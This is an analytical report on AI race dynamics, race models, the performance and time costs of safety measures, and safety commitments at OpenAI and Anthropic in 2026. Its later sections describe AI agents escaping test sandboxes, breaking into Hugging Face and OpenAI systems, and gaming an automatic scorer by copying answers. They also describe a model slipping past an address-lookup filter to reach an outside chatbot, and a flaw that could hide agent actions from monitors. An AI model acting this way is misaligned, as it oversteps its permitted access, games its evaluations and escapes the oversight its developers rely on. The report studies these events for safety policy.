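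One company slowing down reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every company. If a single company slows to the common-rule pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also does little. Gan finds that if every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, racing companies would move more of the remainder into capability research, and the probability would fall only to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 per cent. The voluntary White House commitments of September 2026 set no speed limit, so they do not slow the race in the model.

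These percentages are illustrations that depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption of the model, and the results don't measure how strongly the prize motivates real companies.

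If the full-speed probability is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the baseline. The contest also accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule, at 44 per cent compared with 65 per cent in the baseline, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the forces. Below a full-speed probability of about 12 per cent, the calibration stops working because companies would race at least that fast even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but these do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

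The model's most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. Half of the normal safety learning in the model happens as months pass, without any dedicated computing power. If nobody learned anything about safety during a delay, waiting would only prolong exposure to dangerous AI, and even companies under a common rule would have no reason to slow down. The benefit of the common rule therefore depends on safety research making progress in those extra months.

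The model also leaves out foreign competitors, which matters most in a crisis between states. Gan finds that companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set if each published its research immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. But foreign rivals would read the same publications, which a government at war would hardly accept.

### When competitors can see each other slow down

In both these models, competitors choose their strategy once and never react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. The danger comes from developing it further, so a firm that has stopped can keep selling what it already has. Each firm keeps going whatever its rival does when the risk is low, but if the risk is high enough, each would rather stop only if the other stops too.

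If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue. Both may keep racing until disaster is certain if they learn of a stop only after a long delay, or if each thinks the other is likely to be the sort that would never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or keep racing until disaster is certain, depending on what each expects the other to do. A military crisis would probably damage both trust and the flow of information, so it could start a race between competitors that had been willing to stop.

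Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and then speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. Both firms race when the hazard is low. When it is high, a full-speed race is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At hazard levels in between, either pattern can be stable. Keeping AI models secret makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds.

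This is compatible with the finding that ignorance makes a race safer, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a leader a reason to cut safety, while seeing that a rival has slowed down gives it a reason to slow down too. But real monitoring would often reveal both, since an inspector who can confirm that a Chinese company has paused its training can probably also tell how good its latest model is.

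*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives keep building AI while warning of disaster and asking for regulation.

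### Whether a race serves a state's own interest

The usual argument for racing is that a country is better off going ahead whatever its rival does. If China paused, the United States could win by continuing, and if China did not, the United States would have to continue to avoid falling behind. On this view, both countries might prefer that neither raced, but neither can safely stop alone.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reply that this is true only if losing control of AI would be a fairly small disaster. They model two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant thinking. Each state can race, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which brings none. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, but is less likely to. They let the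 harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of a safe victory, as the harm from human extinction surely would.

Their formulas give two thresholds for that cost. Each state races whatever the other does if the cost is below the lower threshold, and pauses whatever the other does if it is above the higher one. Between the two, each state wants to do what its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust. The table shows the thresholds for two equally capable states. A cost of 1 means a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe victory would be good.

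| Assumptions | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and success depends closely on capability | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but success is less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps some of the benefit, and success depends closely on capability | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If extinction is possible, a cost of ten or more does not seem too high, and at that cost two rational states would pause without needing to trust each other. When the states are unequal, with a moderate lead of 0.2 and the assumptions in the first row, the leader pauses once the cost passes about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The state that is behind keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, because a careful leader gives it a chance to catch up.

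Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had made a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Roussel and colleagues describe them as holding that the race is a problem of trust and that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy, because racing makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. If so, a state that races because it fears for its security makes itself less secure.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of such a race. The first is that the state that starts it may lose. The second is that it may provoke a war, because AI is much harder to count than missiles, and each side could misjudge the other's strength or fear that the balance of power was about to shift. A government that believed its rival was close to a decisive advantage might attack first. The authors doubt that leaders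 who regard superintelligence as science fiction would attack a nuclear power over it, but note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. The third danger is that the winner loses control of its AI, which would make winning worthless.

They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint to beat China could prompt it to start racing. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), however, specialists disagree over whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

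The argument for restraint has merit, but a war would weaken it. War makes defeat worse, which moves the states from the third row of the table to the first. The cost at which two equal states would pause without trusting each other then rises from 5.9 to 8.9. Below that cost, they would pause only if they trusted each other, and a war destroys trust. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor, though the paper acknowledges that a president facing an election every four years may have other priorities.

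Officials' beliefs about the danger matter more than the danger itself. To show that concern is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of Americans, open letters from researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and President Biden's executive order that year. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, little of it shows what Chinese leaders think, and President Trump has since revoked the order.

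In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. These statements suggest that the people closest to the technology take the danger seriously. But they spoke in peacetime, and each may have been counting on the others to slow down too.

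### What people do in a laboratory race

Theorists assume that competitors calculate well, but people often do not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a test of how people behave, in which each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

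In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned them more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but then risked losing everything, a risk the player behind did not face. The chance of that loss rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

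The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and those predictions failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent played no more safely than those who faced 60 per cent. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. A group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, added later, did differ from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports more Unsafe play at the higher risks, while the discussion and the regressions point to less.

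In analyses the researchers had not planned, players tended to copy their opponents. For someone who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This is the study's clearest finding, although it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057) in the statistical model the researchers had registered beforehand.

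The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind causes recklessness, is weaker. In one version of the full analysis, when both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). In a nearly identical version that omits the player's first move, the effect is not significant (p = 0.113). In the simplest versions the effect is reversed, and players who were ahead took slightly more risks. The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea that recklessness is contagious, but only slight support to the idea that falling behind causes it.

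In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The race models depend on a disaster that hurts everyone, so the results are limited evidence about that kind of catastrophe. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, compared the results with published data on people, and added races with three to five players. They first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions about the rules, the state of play and the payoffs. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoff of a choice. Rewording the description of the game could also change what the models did.

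The models had no common strategy. Two that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to an opponent's move or to being behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Having AI agents act out a crisis is therefore a risky way to forecast one, since the result might depend on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions.

Role-playing exercises with people come closer to a real crisis. In Intelligence Rising, participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 of these games over four years. It describes races as destabilising. Players reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These observations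 come from people who helped run the exercise, and there was no comparison group, so they are more useful for suggesting what could go wrong than for showing how often it would.

Laboratory games and role-plays cannot reproduce the stakes of a real decision, in which a president might lose a war rather than a few points. Those stakes could make a president more careful or more desperate, and the experiments do not show which. Officials in a real crisis would also have secret intelligence about the rival, some of it wrong, and advisers with careers to protect.

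In all of the models and games above, the competitor that gains from speed also decides how much safety to give up, as at Windscale. But a real government can leave that decision to an independent body, as the United States did with the FDA and the Covid vaccines. The models then no longer describe its situation, provided that it lets the body say no during a crisis.

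## What safety measures cost in performance and time

Safety training can make a model worse at reasoning, filters and monitors use computing power, and testing takes weeks. Researchers often call these losses the alignment tax or the safety tax. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues represents them as a single quantity, although they vary widely between precautions.

### Reasoning lost to safety training

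*SAVeR²* (2026), a proposal for training reasoning models to behave safely, defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score between the start and end of safety training. If the score holds steady or rises, the tax is zero.

In the best-known measurement, safety training greatly reduced a model's performance. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, used s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons step by step. They trained one copy on 1,000 short, flat refusals of harmful requests, and another on 1,000 examples from the SafeChain dataset, which contain long reasoning before each answer. They tested each copy on two mathematics tests, a test of graduate-level science and 1,000 harmful questions.

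| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost completely safe on this test, but removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the average reasoning score by only 7.1 points, but left the model answering almost a third of the harmful questions. The 7.1-point figure is uncertain because nearly half of it comes from three extra wrong answers on a mathematics test with just 30 questions.

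The loss in performance also varied between models. With SafeChain, a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 lost only 1.0 point on the science test, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8.1 points and became no safer.

DeepSeek's model may have lost so little because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the smaller model's own reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it. *ThinkSafe* (2026) applies a similar idea. It steers a model to write its own examples of safe reasoning, then trains the model on them. On a very small model, this gave better safety than a standard reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another approach,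 which freezes the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest to refuse. The *SAVeR²* method picks moderately difficult training examples and rewards answers that a program can check.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods available by then reduced the loss of reasoning ability from safety training but did not quite eliminate it. The large losses in *Safety Tax* came from 10 to 15 minutes of training on eight chips, which is far cruder than a commercial developer's training would be. Careful safety training therefore probably reduces a frontier model's reasoning ability only a little, though this evidence comes from much smaller models. If so, a government in a hurry would gain little capability by skipping it.

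### Filters, monitors and refusals

A misuse filter is a separate system that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It uses computing power and sometimes refuses harmless requests. Anthropic designed its first such filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. They cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

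A year later, the filters needed much less computing power. The original system ran separate language models over every request and answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that instead checks every exchange with a linear probe, a simple formula that adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. The probe sends only the most suspicious 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier. The new system needs 3.5 per cent of the extra computing power that the old one did, which adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running the model.

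The newer, more efficient system also appears to be harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. But expert attackers with automated tools broke an intermediate version.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87 per cent drop Anthropic reports, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found that their own build of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic, and compared with that build, the drop is about a third.

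Monitoring an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) currently takes far more computing power than filtering. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Detectors that use little computing power check each step of the model's output and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning in detail. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

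The computing power that safety measures use could be used for other things. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. With a fixed number of chips, a 20 per cent overhead leaves about 17 per cent less capacity for everything else.

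An overhead can also be expressed as a delay. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, making up for an overhead takes 6 × log₂(1 + overhead) months. An overhead of 20 per cent on all of a company's computing would set it back by about seven weeks, and an overhead of 1 per cent by less than three days. The delay does not grow from year to year.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

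Testing delays a release only if the developer has to wait for the results. Outside experts searched the first versions of OpenAI's o1 model for dangers for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024. They tested successive versions while OpenAI was still developing the model, so their work probably delayed the release by less than six weeks.

By 2026, safety work was delaying training itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it confirmed this 25 days later in *Path to Astra*. Astra was on the market by 11 September, at most five weeks after the company's most serious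 warning.

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company announced on 18 August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

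Two weeks is an underestimate of the disruption, because the largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI made the announcement, as were many smaller jobs that engineers had to move into more secure environments. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

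OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It also abandoned a training run and planned to start it over, so it lost work as well as time. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, after OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment and fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

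A company that delays loses its position only if its rivals keep going. Anthropic said in August that it could continue without a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this might put Anthropic and OpenAI on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training after its models escaped from test environments, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

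Some of these costs will recur. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. A developer that followed this advice would face a review at each large run as well as before each release.

### How much lead a delay uses up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a month's delay is equivalent to losing about 1.2 points. The table applies this rate to the measures above and to the one-year delay in Gan's model.

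| Measure | Time | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters adding 1% to all computing | 3 days | 0.1 |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | 0.5 |
| Extra evaluation of Astra | 25 days | 1.0 |
| Outside testing, if all other work stops | 6 weeks | 1.6 |
| Monitoring adding 20% to all computing | 7 weeks | 1.8 |
| One-year delay under a common rule | 12 months | 14 |

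The first six rows add up to just under five months, or 5.5 points. That is a high estimate for these measures, because some of them overlapped and OpenAI does not monitor all of its computing. The total leaves out the hold on OpenAI's largest run and the work lost with the abandoned run.

Among American companies, even the shortest of these delays could change who is ahead. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. GPT-4 led for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). After that the lead changed about every three months. In November 2026 Epoch found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level, so neither company has a lead it could use for safety work.

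A company that loses two weeks gives up only half a point on Epoch's index. Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval for OpenAI's o3 model ran from 145.3 to 148.5, so the index could not reliably detect a difference that small. Customers might not notice the difference either, but they would notice if a rival released a new model first.

The United States has more time to spare against China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Two pauses like OpenAI's would take less than a month. Doing all six of the smaller measures one after another would take less than the average lead of seven months but more than the shortest lead of four. A one-year delay that applied only to American companies would probably put China ahead.

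Other measurements suggest a smaller gap. Epoch AI also compares closed models with the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, and finds that the open models have lagged by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Converting points to time is only approximate, since 8 points would take almost seven months at 14 points a year. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap between the US and China as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

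Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Epoch's index is a better guide than a developer's own list because it combines many tests and tracks the gap between US and Chinese models over several years. But an official who wanted to cut safety testing could easily find a measure on which China had already caught up.

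These figures can be put into the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, which expresses a team's lead as a multiple of what the team would gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose that full precautions delay a team by three months. A country seven months ahead then has a lead of 2.3 and would keep every precaution, even if it considered its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1). A company one month ahead has a lead of only 0.33, and the risk of disaster is 17 per cent at an enmity of 0.4 and 67 per cent at an enmity of 1. On these assumptions, the race between American companies puts more pressure on safety than the race with China, although officials talk far more about China.

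The result depends on the assumed delay of three months. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a frontier model completely safe, and the measures in the table do not achieve it. If full precautions took a year, the country's lead would shrink to 0.58, and at an enmity of 1 the risk of disaster would be 42 per cent.

### Measures that pay for themselves

Some safety work also gives the developer a better or more secure product. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes. In July 2026 OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks because it had failed in ways that existing tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used those failures to write new tests.

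Outside reviewers can find problems that a company's own staff overlook. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Reuters reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but that they had not checked the fixes. METR is also one of four groups working inside the company under the arrangement described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This arrangement could also shorten delays if assessors can begin before a model is finished.

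Safety measures may save the most time by preventing incidents. The July break-in led OpenAI to pause for at least two weeks, and the company admitted in its technical report on the incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A precaution that adds one day to a training run saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a two-week pause by more than one in fourteen, or about 7 percentage points. That is hard for a single measure to achieve in normal times, but it was much easier in 2026, when OpenAI paused twice in about two months.

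This calculation includes only the company's own losses. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations had to investigate and repair what the agents had done. Outsiders can also benefit from safety work. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software, and its maintainers released updated versions. A company has little commercial reason to pay for safety that mostly protects others. This is a small-scale example of Gan's hazard externality.

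The evidence that safety earns customers' trust is weaker. Less than two months after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had to turn away new Pro subscribers because existing customers were using Astra so heavily. At least some people kept paying for a capable model despite the company's very public safety failure, though large business customers may be less forgiving.

### Why an army would count the cost differently

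Anthropic measured its refusal rate on ordinary traffic, which differs from a defence laboratory's. A chemist who works on protection against nerve agents has to ask about nerve agents, and the filters are meant to block such questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that even their improved probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Similarly, a military hacking unit would want the same ability to break into protected systems that made Astra Critical. A filter that adds only 1 per cent to computing use might still block most of what these users want the model for, so they have a reason to remove it even when they are in no hurry.

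A company that delays a model loses sales if a rival releases one first. An armed force may hardly notice a month's delay in peacetime, since buying equipment often takes years, but in a war a model that arrives after the battle is useless. Six weeks of outside testing would exceed the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models. A lead on Epoch's index is worth little to an army that takes a year longer than its enemy to deploy new models. Officers who want to catch up could gain more by speeding up purchasing and training than by cutting a few weeks of tests.

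Secrecy makes some precautions easier and others harder. Keeping a model off the internet takes little extra work on a classified network that is already isolated. Outside evaluation is harder because evaluators need security clearances, and few people have both a clearance and the necessary skills.

An army is also harmed directly by some failures that, at a software company, would harm the customers instead. If a model misidentifies a target or invents intelligence, the army's own soldiers may die. This gives commanders a good reason to keep tests of accuracy and reliability, even under pressure. They have much less reason to keep safeguards that protect outsiders or limit which requests the model will carry out, so a military user would probably drop those first.

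## Whether competition makes AI companies release models too early

An AI company that tests a new model for another six weeks may see a rival launch first. OpenAI and Anthropic both address this problem in their safety policies, which allow them to do less on safety if their rivals do.

### What the companies promised and what they changed

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its safeguards against a dangerous capability if another developer builds or releases a model with a High or Critical level of that capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause soon drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported.

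The clause makes some sense for misuse but much less for accidents. If a rival's model will help anyone design a weapon, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same request, because the user can go elsewhere. But a model that breaks out of its test environment does damage however careless the rival is, so two careless companies are more dangerous than one. The framework covers both kinds of danger, and OpenAI itself judges whether lowering its safeguards would raise the overall risk. The duty to stay more protective than the rival is also a weak limit, since OpenAI could lower its safeguards a long way and still be more protective than a very careless rival.

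In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported that by August the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, and it removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

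Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act; American politics had turned against regulation; and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND study that described securing model weights against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

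The company was blunter about competition in the press, telling Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic sets out the argument more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for, and it gave up the promise on that expectation.

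In Gan's model, even one company slowing down alone lowers the risk considerably, which gives some reason to doubt the argument. Anthropic's position is stronger if the company that pauses is more careful than the others, or does safety research that the others would not do in its place.

The July 2026 version of the policy still promises delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

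- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

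In other cases Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision open. Neither promise would likely bind it at the end of 2026, even if its models were capable enough. Its best model is roughly level with OpenAI's, so it lacks a clear lead, and its rivals' recent security failures make it hard to be confident that they have all contained the risk.

Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions had also loosened the policy. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval made teams rush their evaluations. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of security to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that level had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend on insiders stealing the model. That may be right, but changing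 a standard just as it comes into force makes a company's compliance harder to judge.

Anthropic did keep its third level of safeguards, which includes inexpensive filters against weapons requests. It applied that level without being certain that its models were dangerous enough to need it, and says the cost was reasonable. Competition seems to have put more pressure on the promise to stop than on safeguards that cost little.

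### Shorter reviews and disputed releases

OpenAI's safety reviews seem to have become shorter as its rivals caught up. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened them since GPT-4. No later model has led the field for as long as GPT-4 did. One would expect shorter reviews if close rivals lead companies to test less.

But the reviews could have become shorter for other reasons. Under its framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and adds slower studies by experts when its safety reviewers want more evidence. It also ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models adapted from one it has already judged to be below the High threshold. Automation and frequent small updates could shorten the average review without making it less thorough. A better sign of haste would be a serious fault that OpenAI's older, longer reviews would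 have caught.

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits claiming that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic (too eager to please users) and psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The Florida Attorney General sued in 2026, similarly alleging that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety. If the plaintiffs can prove the internal warnings existed, those warnings would be good evidence of a premature release. To show that competition caused it, the plaintiffs would also have to prove that a rival's plans affected the release date.

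These cases also show a limit of using a developer's own policy as the standard. OpenAI's framework covers severe harms such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so a model could pass every test in it and still harm a vulnerable user. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category under the framework because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and said it would address political manipulation through its usage rules and monitoring. OpenAI gave no competitive reason for the change, which may simply have reflected a disagreement about which risks belong in the framework.

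A more direct test came in February 2026, when a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI rejected the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). A ruling against the company would be much stronger evidence of a premature release than the accusation.

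### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure happened during testing, before any release. In July 2026, its agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities and was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

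The agents escaped through Artifactory, an internal store from which they could install software. The table, based on OpenAI's technical report, shows how the company responded to each warning.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the store | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
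| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline and blocked the flaws it had found |
| 7 July | | Resumed its cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Found a new flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Detected the activity, warned Hugging Face and told the public |

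Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found ways to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks. They looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The makers of ExploitGym had included the impossible tasks by mistake, because it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable.

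OpenAI's training was partly at fault. In one run, agents learned to probe their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and earned full credit, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

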